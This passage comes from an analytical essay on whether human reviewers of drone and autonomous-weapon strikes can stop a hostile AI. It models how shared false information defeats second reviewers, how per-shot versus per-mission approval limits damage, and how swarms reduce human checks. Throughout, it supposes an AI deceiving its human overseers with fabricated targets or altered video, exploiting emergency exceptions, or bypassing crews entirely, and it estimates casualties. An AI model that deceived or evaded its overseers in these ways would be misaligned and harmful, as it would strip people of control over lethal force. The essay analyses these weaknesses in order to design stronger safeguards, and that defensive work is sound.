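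Airports partly address the same problem by inserting fictional images of weapons into real X-rays, so that screeners regularly encounter threats and supervisors can measure how many they catch. Military exercises could plant false targets in the recommendations of a system that is otherwise accurate enough to earn the targeting staff's trust. Planting them during live operations would be much more dangerous, because a reviewer who missed one might approve a real strike.

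## Whether a second person adds protection

A second reviewer may reject a machine's wrong recommendation that the first would accept. Armed forces rely on this check most heavily for nuclear weapons, and American rules forbid anyone to be alone with one.

### Two people and a coded lock

Two-person control of American nuclear weapons requires two authorised people who are both qualified in the task, because someone who doesn't know the correct procedure can't detect a colleague's error. The rule covers maintenance and transport as well as launch. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers must turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both at once. A second pair in another launch centre normally has to do the same before a missile leaves its silo.

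Many of the weapons also have a permissive action link, a coded lock that physically prevents firing without a higher authority's approval. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because some of those weapons were on allied bases. Delegation Risk Framework's *Nuclear Launch Authority* notes that the lock works even against people with physical access to the weapon.

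The lock works only if its code stays secret. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the missiles' unlocking code set to eight zeros for years, which the Air Force denied. A code would also give little protection if it were stored on a network that a hostile AI had entered.

The second person mainly guards against an insider who is disturbed, corrupt or careless. This protection doesn't extend to the President. According to Delegation Risk Framework, only the President can authorise nuclear use, and the Secretary of Defense transmits the order but can't veto it. If a president ordered a launch because of a false warning of attack, the order and the codes would be genuine, and the launch officers would be following procedure when they turned their switches.

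On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live American missile warning system, and displays at the North American air defence headquarters, the bomber and missile command and the Pentagon all showed a large Soviet attack. Having qualified people at all three sites did not help detect the error because they received the same data. Officers identified the warning as false within minutes by checking the satellites and radars directly, which showed no missiles.

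The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says nuclear weapons systems are designed so that several things must go wrong before an accidental or unauthorised launch. In most past incidents, only one or two things went wrong. But the group also found that individual safeguards routinely fail, so fewer can be working on a given day than the design includes.

### What a drone crew shares

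A Reaper's pilot and sensor operator divide the work of a strike. The U.S. Air Force manual requires a qualified sensor operator, or one training for the role, to work the laser whenever the crew uses live weapons. This gives some of the protection of two-person control. If a hostile AI bribed, threatened or persuaded a pilot to attack a town, the sensor operator in the next seat might notice, object and steer the missile away with the laser.

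The second crew member offers much less protection if false information reaches both. Both watch the same video, receive the same order and use the same control-station software. The manual requires the crew to positively identify the target before release, but doesn't require each member to do so separately. It also instructs crews carrying live weapons to stay "two switch positions" away from release until they intend to fire. The switches are the master arm and the trigger, and the manual doesn't assign them to different people. Having two switches protects well against accidental release, which is presumably the reason for the rule.

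For takeoff and landing, the manual requires the sensor operator to select a different camera and video source from the pilot's, evidently because a second view helps guard against a crash. The manual's chapter on attacking ground targets has no equivalent rule, though the separate tactics manuals may have one. Such a rule would be hard to apply in an attack because the nose camera isn't much use for studying a courtyard from several miles away. Even with two suitable cameras, an intruder on the link or in the control station might be able to alter both pictures.

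The Pentagon's design guide recommends separate arm and fire messages, but one controller may send both, and that controller may be software. Another precept requires the controller to get permission from the command authority before firing. In the guide's example, an operator mistakenly asks to fire on friendly troops, and a commander recognises them and refuses. The commander makes a real second judgement, but the guide doesn't require a lock that holds the weapon until the commander's own message reaches it.

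It is hard to tell from public documents whether any conventional unmanned weapon needs technically separate consents from two people. The Reaper manual describes no such requirement, but another weapon may have one, since armed forces seldom publish the details of their firing circuits.

### The arithmetic of a shared picture

Suppose each reviewer misses a deception with probability p. If two reviewers err independently, both miss it with probability p². With p = 0.3, a second reviewer cuts the share of missed deceptions from 30% to 9%.

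That calculation fails if the same thing fools both. Reliability engineers have a simple correction, the beta-factor model, which splits misses into two kinds. A share β comes from a common cause, such as a false picture on both screens, and defeats both reviewers at once. The remaining misses are personal lapses, such as looking away at the wrong moment, and these are independent. The chance that both reviewers miss the deception is then about

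βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.3 and β = 0.8, the first term is 0.24 and the second is 0.0036, so the pair misses about 24% of deceptions, compared with 30% for one reviewer and 9% for two independent reviewers. The values of p and β are illustrative because nobody has published measurements of either for drone crews.

The table extends the same formula to larger groups by replacing the square with a higher power. It keeps p at 0.3.

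| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Two reviewers | Three reviewers | Five reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 9% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 7% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 1 (everyone fooled together) | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The chance of a miss can't fall below βp, however many people review the target. When β is 0.8, adding a controller, a lawyer and a general to the original two reviewers makes almost no difference. Two reviewers with a β of 0.2 are half as likely to miss as five with a β of 0.8.

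The Union of Concerned Scientists' *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety* makes the same point with alarm clocks. Someone afraid of oversleeping might plug in several clock radios set to different stations, but a power cut would silence them all.

For similar pieces of hardware, engineers often set β, the share of failures that affect both at once, at a tenth or less. A much higher value seems reasonable for people facing deliberate deception, because the adversary can choose a falsehood that works on everyone. The value should also depend on the type of attack. If a hostile AI has removed the children from a video, a second viewer can't see them either. If the video is genuine and only the software's description is misleading, the second viewer may notice what the first missed, as the analysts in Florida did when they reported children in the Uruzgan convoy.

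Breast cancer screening offers some support for the second case. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, because the second catches some cancers that the first misses. Both look at the same image, but the image is accurate, and each can form a judgement before hearing the other's.

### Crews of two

The model can't show whether real pairs behave like independent reviewers. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this by comparing people working alone with crews of two. Psychologists had reasons to expect crews to do either better or worse, since people often work harder when someone else is present but also tend to make less effort when they share responsibility. In one earlier study of people watching a screen for brief flashes, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

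Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the full account. The 144 students flew four simulated flights, 48 of them alone and the other 96 in pairs. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, followed their progress on a map and watched several gauges. An automated aid announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told the students that the aid was very reliable but could be wrong, and that the map and gauges were always right.

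The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In the pairs, one student handled the controls and both were responsible for monitoring. The "co-pilot" also had to do multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

Across all crews, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either figure. If the members of a pair had checked each other independently, pairs should have missed only about 0.6 events and followed about 1.8 wrong instructions. An experiment of this size could fail to detect a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected one that large.

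These students had access to correct information throughout, so their failure is more troubling than a failure to detect a faked video. But they were novices, and the co-pilots were busy with arithmetic. A second person whose only job was to check might have done better. Sensor operators are also busy running the cameras and the laser during the minutes when doubts about the target matter most.

The experiment also tested three remedies. Telling participants they must verify the aid's instructions didn't significantly reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Training participants about automation bias reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but had no effect on missed events.

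Mosier and colleagues (2001) reported a companion experiment with professional pilots in a more realistic simulator. Automation bias persisted in crews of two, despite prompts and training to verify the automation's output. As Skitka notes, that experiment had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it shows that professional crews make these errors but not how much the second pilot helped.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all the pilots in the research shut down an engine after a false fire alert that the other instruments contradicted. In an earlier study, many pilots later remembered seeing other signs of fire, although the simulator had shown none. Crews of two had the same false memories. Agreement between two people about what they saw before a strike may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems, both for the commander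 at the time and for investigators afterwards.

### When more guards make a place less safe

The crew experiments suggest that a second person may add little protection. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding people can reduce security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged American nuclear sites to hire more guards, but Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure.

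Adding a component can create a new way for the whole system to fail. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* illustrates this with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A second engine protects against the failure of the first, but it could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, an extra guard could turn out to be an insider who helps the attackers. Each additional reviewer of a drone strike needs a terminal, an account and a connection, and a hostile AI might be able to exploit any of them. This is a serious drawback if one compromised reviewer can approve a strike alone, but a smaller one if every reviewer has to agree.

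Another problem is what Sagan calls social shirking, where people take less care because they expect others to do the job. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several teams should have checked the missiles, but for about 36 hours nobody noticed that the warheads were missing from storage. The designer Don Norman, who endorsed Sagan's argument in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), thought such lapses happen despite training. *Redundancy and Reliability* presents a formal model in which free-riding can make a system with more backups less reliable.

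Sagan also worried about overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take greater risks. A commander might approve a doubtful strike because a lawyer, a targeteer and two crew members have all looked at it.

Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a generic security force supported the first two mechanisms. Overcompensation didn't reduce security by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to an insider. A simulation mostly works out the consequences of its assumptions, so this support is modest.

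Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, objected that Sagan's numbers were assumptions too. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is 0% effective. If each additional guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current level, the force's effectiveness soon approaches 100% and stays there as many more guards are added. Bunn found no public data that would show which assumption is right, and suggested collecting some from exercises with mock attackers.

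Even Sagan's example supports adding a second person. One guard alone succeeds 75% of the time. With two guards, each is only 60% effective, but if they work independently, at least one succeeds 84% of the time. Overall protection starts to decline with the third guard. So the example is a better argument against long chains of approval than against pairs.

Bunn added that a larger force can make two-person control possible, because a small one may not have enough people to keep two at every critical post. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, went further and called redundancy, as Sagan discussed it, "of little relevance" to nuclear security. According to Ghaffarzadegan, one of Apostolakis's doubts was whether an extra guard counts as redundancy, since a single guard can't necessarily do the whole job. A drone's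 sensor operator is similarly a specialist with a different task, so two specialists shouldn't be counted as two complete reviews of the target.

### What would make the second person count

To add protection, the second person needs a different source of information from the first. An officer who opened the original satellite images of Minab would have been a more useful second reviewer than another officer reading the same target file.

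The second person also has to receive that information and send their consent through different channels from the first person's. If both consents pass through the same control-station computer, an intruder there might be able to supply both. It would be safer to use something like a permissive action link, with a separate device on the weapon that withholds firing power until it receives a code that the crew doesn't have and the AI can't reach. This would help against bypass as well as deception, which human review alone can't do.

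Placing the second person elsewhere adds protection because people in one room tend to use the same software, answer to the same commander and pick up each other's excitement. Distance also makes it harder for an intruder to reach both people. But a distant reviewer depends more on networks, so moving someone to another building and giving them the same video could reduce protection.

The last requirement is that the second person be free in practice to refuse. In a Reaper crew, the pilot is an officer and the sensor operator is enlisted, and by the time either could object, a general has usually approved the strike. Civil aviation learned about this problem at Tenerife in 1977. As a KLM jumbo jet began its takeoff run in fog, the flight engineer asked whether another jumbo had left the runway. The captain dismissed the question, and the two planes collided, killing 583 people. Airlines have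 since trained junior crew to speak up and captains to listen.

A second officer may have stopped a Soviet submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges around the submarine, B-59. By one crew member's account, the captain ordered his men to ready the torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, an officer of equal rank aboard as the flotilla's chief of staff, talked him out of it. Historians dispute how close the submarine came to firing. If the account is right, Arkhipov had no better information than the captain, and his main advantages were that he was calmer and had enough rank to disagree.

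A procedure could encourage such disagreement by having the second person judge the target before learning what the first decided, and by letting them refuse without proving that the target is wrong. Supervisors would also have to accept an occasional mistaken refusal.

### Delay, cost and lost targets

One of the military's strongest objections to adding a second reviewer is that it increases mistaken refusals. If each of two people wrongly rejects 5% of sound strikes, and they err independently, together they reject nearly 10%. Making the reviewers more independent increases their chance of catching a deception, but it also increases the number of legitimate targets they lose, and some of those targets will go on to kill people.

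Nuclear forces face a similar conflict. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan on what Peter Feaver called the "always/never dilemma", in which the weapons must always work when the authorities want them to and never otherwise. An unauthorised nuclear explosion would be so catastrophic that commanders have accepted much inconvenience to prevent one. A single Hellfire missile does far less damage, so it is reasonable to accept less inconvenience to prevent an unauthorised launch.

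How much harm it does to wait for a second person depends on the strike, as it does when a crew telephones to confirm an order. For a deliberate strike, someone in another building could look at separate evidence the day before, but the crew of an air defence battery may have only seconds to decide.

A truly separate review may need another analyst on every shift, another communications link and sometimes another aircraft. A military could afford this for a small fleet of large drones, but probably not for the cheap first-person-view drones used in Ukraine. Jamming would also become a bigger problem, because the enemy could stop the weapon by cutting either link.

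These objections seem strong against requiring a second person's independent consent for every shot, but much weaker against requiring it for planned strikes or any strike outside an active battlefield. Strikes on absurd targets, such as the crew's own capital, fall into the second group, where the military loses little by waiting.

If there is an exception for emergencies and software can declare the emergency, whoever controls the software can skip the second consent. A safer design would have the ground crew decide before takeoff where the exception applies, and set that area in hardware that nobody can change over the network.

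## Whether approving each shot limits the damage

Two reviewers who share the same false beliefs about a situation may both approve a strike they should have rejected. But a hostile AI that wanted to kill many people with conventional weapons would usually need many strikes, and each would give somebody another chance to notice that something was wrong. Human approval could therefore be useful even if it is unreliable, because it might end an attack early even if it didn't prevent the first shot. Scharre's comparison of the operator to a circuit breaker relies on this reasoning.

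### The arithmetic of many approvals

Suppose each review exposes the deception with probability d, and exposure raises an alarm that grounds every aircraft. If the reviews are independent, the chance that N shots all pass unnoticed is

(1 − d)^N

Even reviewers who each miss nine false targets in ten (d = 0.1) would probably catch an attack that takes many shots. The attacker has a 35% chance of getting ten shots past them, and about a one in 38,000 chance of getting 100 past them. If the attacker keeps going until somebody notices, an average of nine shots succeed first.

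If one approval releases all the weapons, the same d applies only once, so an attacker with 100 weapons has a 90% chance of using all of them. The table compares the two arrangements, assuming that every weapon released hits its target.

| Chance that a review exposes the deception (d) | Chance that ten separate reviews all miss it | Average hits from 100 weapons, one approval each | Average hits from 100 weapons, one approval for all |
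| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 60% | 19 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 9 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 2 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1 | 50 |

Someone who approves a whole mission makes fewer decisions and can spend longer on each. But to keep the average down to nine hits, that person would have to detect 91% of deceptions, whereas the people approving single shots needed to detect only 10%.

In theory, the case for approving each shot is strong, even with poor reviewers, but it assumes that exposing the attack stops it and that each review is a fresh chance to catch it.

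### What an alarm has to do

A reviewer can reject a false target without detecting the attack that put it there. If a school appears on a target list, the obvious explanation is an old database, so the reviewer may just remove the school and go on to the next target.

Suppose reviewers reject 30% of false targets, but only a third of those rejections lead anyone to suspect an intruder. On average, seven strikes would succeed before anyone became suspicious. If every rejection raised suspicion, the average would be a little over two. Armed forces could therefore prevent many of these strikes by treating each false target they catch as a possible attack until someone has explained it, although in a busy war they would also have to investigate many clerical errors.

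Somebody also has to be willing to ground the fleet. The American military grounded all its Osprey aircraft in December 2023, but it took a week to do so after a crash off Japan, and no war depended on them. American forces hit the school in Minab on the first day of the war in Iran, and the heavy fighting went on for about six weeks, during which they struck more than 13,000 targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief*. That terrible mistake did not halt the strikes, although commanders had less cause to stop than they would during a hostile AI's attack, because nobody had reason to think an intruder was choosing the targets.

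The alarm also takes time to spread. In Kunduz, about 25 minutes passed between the gunship's first shots and its headquarters realizing that it was firing on a hospital. At the pace of the first day in Iran, American forces would have made about 17 more strikes in that time. If all the strikes happen at once, even alert reviewers will raise the alarm too late to stop any of them.

An alarm sent over a network the AI controls may also fail to arrive. A commander would need another way to reach the crews, such as a telephone line the targeting system does not use.

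### When the same deception keeps working

The formula treats the reviews as independent, but a lie that deceives one crew will often deceive the next for the same reason. A crew that believed the first false report about a militant network has, if anything, more reason to believe the second.

Suppose reviewers never notice half of all possible deceptions, and each review has a 20% chance of exposing any of the others. The first review still exposes 10% of deceptions. But the chance that ten shots pass unnoticed is 55%, compared with 35% in the independent model, and the chance that 100 pass is 50%, compared with one in 38,000. Beyond a certain point, more reviews add almost nothing. Shared video limits the value of a second reviewer in the same way.

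In the worst case the AI bypasses the crew altogether. Nobody reviews anything, d is zero, and the number of shots makes no difference.

But a long attack is also riskier for the attacker, because each strike leaves bodies, witnesses and news reports. The tenth review may therefore be much more likely to expose the deception than the first. In Kabul, journalists needed less than two weeks to show that the dead man was an aid worker. A hostile AI would have to escape detection in many such investigations if it spread its strikes over months, but in none if it made them all within an hour. Approving each shot therefore probably limits the damage quite well in a slow campaign but rather poorly in a sudden attack.

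### From each shot to each mission

All of this assumes that a person approves every shot. Weapons designers have been moving away from requiring that approval, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

The change begins with terminal guidance, in which a pilot selects a target and software steers the drone through the last part of its flight. The Decoder reports that autonomous navigation raises the hit rate of first-person-view drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, which gives commanders a strong reason to keep using it. A person still chooses each target, but if jamming has cut the link, nobody can call off the attack after the software takes over.

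A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Some types wait for an operator's approval before attacking. Others, such as the Harpy, can select and attack a target under conditions people set beforehand, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. People approve those attacks only by deciding to launch the weapon, which may be hours before anyone knows what it will hit.

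Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) defines a swarm as a group of autonomous systems that carry out a common mission with limited human control. The drones exchange information and redistribute targets after losses, so a hundred drones flying pre-programmed routes are a large salvo rather than a swarm. With Swarmer's Styx system, an operator defines the mission and the target area, and the drones coordinate parts of the attack without a separate human command for every decision.

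A salvo can also depend on a single approval. Russia sends hundreds of Shahed drones against Ukraine in one raid, and each generally follows the route planners assigned it. The drones have little intelligence, but no one reviews individual targets after launch. Someone who corrupted the list of coordinates beforehand would need to get past the reviewers only once.

Approving an area rather than each shot leaves another gap. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported that a Swedish drone had chosen and bombed a target by itself, using a map a human had drawn. The person who draws such a map decides where the drone may attack without seeing what it will find there. If a hostile AI altered the map or the drone's target recognition after approval, the reviewer could not catch the change because the review would already be over.

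Many of these systems have more than one mode. Alex Fink, who runs Swarmer's American business, described two to the news agency AFP (Kyiv Post, *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*). In one, the drones fly to an area by themselves and human pilots take over for the attack. In the other, operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. Fink said the company wants humans to decide what counts as a valid target. That intention is reassuring, but the mode is presumably a software setting that an intruder might change.

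The second Patriot accident of 2003 shows that changing such a setting can cause an unintended engagement even without an intruder. After the British Tornado was shot down, the Army had crews keep their launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before the system engaged. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a tactical director then ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. The change automatically started an engagement, so the director had in effect given permission to fire, and either didn't know it or had forgotten.

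The Pentagon's design guide allows consent through criteria set in advance, so switching from approving each shot to approving whole missions would not necessarily break its rules. But the switch would remove most of the protection calculated for shot-by-shot approval.

### How many weapons one person supervises

For now, most armed drones have at least one operator each. In *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Richard Drake writes that several people generally run one system and that even one operator per drone is unusually lean. Drake wants one operator to supervise many drones as a "package", setting objectives and constraints while software handles the flying. The operator would still authorise engagements but would have less attention to give each weapon.

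Ukraine has gone furthest in this direction, largely because it is short of soldiers. According to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a Ukrainian officer whose unit had used Swarmer's software in more than 100 operations said that a standard mission needed three people instead of nine. His unit usually flew three drones. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) reported that other units had launched up to eight at once and that testers had flown 25. Mukhina's *One pilot, five bombers* (2026) reported that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, has put a single operator in charge of a whole raid.

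Needing fewer people matters as much here as the number of weapons. If three people do the work of nine, there are six fewer people who might question why the drones are heading for a village.

| Arrangement | People and drones | Status | What a person decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaper | Two crew for one aircraft | In service | Each shot |
| Typical first-person-view drone | Three to six people for one drone | In service in Ukraine and Russia | Each target |
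| Swarmer's software | Three people for about three drones, sometimes up to eight drones | In combat on a small scale | The area and the targets |
| Lasar's Group | One pilot for five bombers | Reported in August 2026 | Details not public |
| American test in Florida | One operator for three drones | Live-fire test | Three strikes commanded together |
| Russian Shahed raid | Hundreds of drones | In service | Routes and targets before launch |

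Accounts of how developed drone swarms are seem to conflict, mainly because people use "swarm" differently. Fink said that Swarmer's early technology had been used in combat since April 2024. Danylo Tsvok, the head of Ukraine's defence AI centre, told AFP that swarms were still being tested, and RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* says that nobody has used them on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Small groups of drones under one operator are clearly in use, but groups of hundreds reacting together are not.

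Human decisions about targets also remain common. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes human oversight as critical in Ukrainian decisions to engage. However, Bondar's April 2026 report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, as quoted by Kyiv Post, found that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

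Cargo flights suggest that drone operators will do less of the flying themselves. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (6 November 2026) described a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software plans the routes for a group of drones. The operator can switch between drones with one click and takes manual control only in the last minutes of the mission. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. Bomber units would presumably want the same improvement, and keeping a person in control for those last minutes would preserve most of the value of approving each shot.

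American forces are mostly still running tests and prize competitions. In Florida, one operator commanded three strike drones that destroyed three targets, a test that Defense and Munitions describes as an early preview of the Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme. CDAO's *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), a call for proposals from the Pentagon's digital and AI office, invited companies to compete in March. The office wants swarms ready to pass to operational units within 90 days, according to MeriTalk.

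In January, the Pentagon also offered up to $100 million for software that lets commanders direct mixed groups of drones in plain language. The general in charge wants people to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" without clicking through menus (Defense One, 2026). Officers have always given human subordinates orders like this, but a sergeant can question a vague or appalling order, whereas here software would turn the commander's sentence into attacks. If a hostile AI controlled that software, the commander's approval would cover whatever the AI did with the sentence.

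### A new command and new rules

The institutions that field autonomous weapons are growing along with the weapons. Replicator, an American programme announced in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap drones, ended in late 2025, and the Pentagon moved its work into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group's original budget for fiscal 2026 was $225.9 million. A few months later, Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) described an effort more than 200 times as large.

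On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Each service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a 30 November memo set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

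A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation. The command's approved mission is to quickly build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities." The mission statement does not mention how many weapons one person may release. A single headquarters could make it easier to set a strict common standard for that number, or it could spread a weak standard and the same control software across every service.

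International rules are further off. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, but they have not agreed on binding rules. Small Wars Journal (2026) attributes this mainly to the United States, China and Russia, which want to keep their flexibility and military edge.

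Pressure for an agreement was building before the treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol due by 2028. Seven other countries wanted a draft a year sooner.

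On 21 November the conference agreed to start developing rules and gave experts two years to draft a text. It did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

Such rules could help if they limited how many attacks one approval may cover. They would not bind a hostile AI, so their effect would depend on whether governments built the limits into their weapons. A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons would also leave out remotely controlled ones such as the Reaper.

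### Five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a more specific rule for the United States. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must respond immediately.

The group bases the figure on research into how quickly people come to understand a situation, including a study of drivers in automated cars. People grasp very little in less than about three seconds, their understanding improves until about seven seconds, and extra time after that helps less. Five seconds is therefore a deliberately low minimum. The group says operators would also need training, as well as displays that show why the machine recommends a target.

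A five-second window is a weak defence against a hostile AI. Five seconds is enough to notice that a weapon is pointing at a friendly aircraft, but not to telephone anyone or check another source. The window would slow an attack a little. If one operator had to spend five seconds on each shot, 100 shots would take just over eight minutes, still much less than the 25 minutes the headquarters needed in Kunduz. With ten operators, they would take 50 seconds. If one window could cover a whole swarm, the rule would delay the attack by only five seconds.

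Other critics make the opposite objection, that any pause for a human decision may be too long. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues that a cycle with a person at the "decide" step can run only at human speed, while an enemy whose machines observe, decide and act without a person may be faster by orders of magnitude. On this view, the side that insists on human control will lose to such an enemy.

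The article's figures come from cyber defence, where attackers who once needed months to exploit a newly disclosed weakness now need less than a day. A strike on a building seems less urgent, since the target cannot move. The argument about urgency applies much better to incoming missiles and drones, and the proposed law already exempts time-critical defence. But a hostile AI could exploit that exemption, as it could any other exception for emergencies.

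The article is more persuasive about what reviewers do. Redoing all the AI's work would cancel the advantage of using it, so in practice the reviewer checks only whether the targets look roughly normal. If that check becomes a formality, d falls to nearly zero, and requiring many approvals gives no more protection than requiring one. The article recommends either slowing or narrowing the system until reviewers can properly check its targets, or admitting that the weapon is autonomous and designing its controls accordingly. Either would protect better against a hostile AI than a person who only appears to be deciding.

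Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* asks whether control is meaningful if someone supervises an autonomous fleet but cannot intervene in real time. Such supervision does little to limit damage, because the supervisor can prevent the next mission but cannot stop one already under way.

### What people on the ground still have to do

Physical work puts a separate limit on an attack. Software can't fuel an aircraft or load its missiles. Drake estimates that older types of drone can need up to 150 to 200 people each for sustained operations, including maintenance, flight and targeting crews. An AI that seized such a fleet would have the weapons already in the air and perhaps those loaded on runways. After that, it would need help from people with good reason to refuse.

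Public figures give a rough idea of the size of that first attack. According to Air Force Times (2026), the Air Force had about 135 Reapers in May 2026 and was flying 56 continuous patrols, called "combat lines", so about 56 aircraft would be on station at any moment. Each Reaper can carry up to eight Hellfires, for a maximum of 448 missiles. However, the patrols are mainly for surveillance, and many aircraft probably carry fewer missiles or none. If half the aircraft carried four each and the rest carried none, the total would be 112.

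The missile that hit the car in Kabul killed ten people. If every missile killed that many, the attack would kill about 1,100 to 4,500 people. This estimate is very crude, since one missile could kill more people in a crowd and many would hit nobody. It also assumes that the AI controlled every patrol at once, which would be far harder than anything GAO's testers are known to have done. Such an attack would be an atrocity on the scale of September 11, but it would end when the missiles ran out and would not threaten the survival of a country, let alone humanity.

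Physical dependence on people stops an open revolt by machines fairly well, but it does little against an AI that deceives people into treating its attack as routine work. Ground crews who believe they are fighting an ordinary war will go on loading missiles every day. American forces hit an average of about 300 targets a day in Iran, so a hostile AI that added a few false ones each day would never run out of weapons.

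TWZ reports that the Air Force's Reaper fleet shrank from 231 to 165 aircraft by October 2025, before the war in Iran reduced it further. TechRadar's *45 MQ-9 Reaper drones have been destroyed in the Iran war* reports about 45 losses in that war. But the Pentagon wants to replace the Reaper with cheaper armed drones that can swarm their targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Air Force Times reports that officials want a design that factories can mass-produce, with output that can grow within months.

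Cheap drones also need fewer people at launch. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026) describes an American system that stores and launches drones from shipping containers. A small container holds 16 drones and a standard one up to about 100. Five standard containers could therefore hold more drones than the whole Reaper patrol has missiles, although each drone would probably do less damage than a Hellfire. People still have to build, load and place the containers, but they may finish that work weeks before the launch order.

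Ukraine used a similar arrangement in June 2025, when 117 drones hidden deep inside Russia attacked Russian bomber bases. Militarnyi reports that the preparation took 18 months, nearly all of it human work in planning, smuggling and positioning. An AI starting from nothing would need accomplices for that work. If an armed force had already put loaded containers around its own bases, the AI would only need to give the launch command. Requiring a soldier to unlock each container by hand would restore much of the AI's dependence on human help, but it would also slow the response to a surprise attack.
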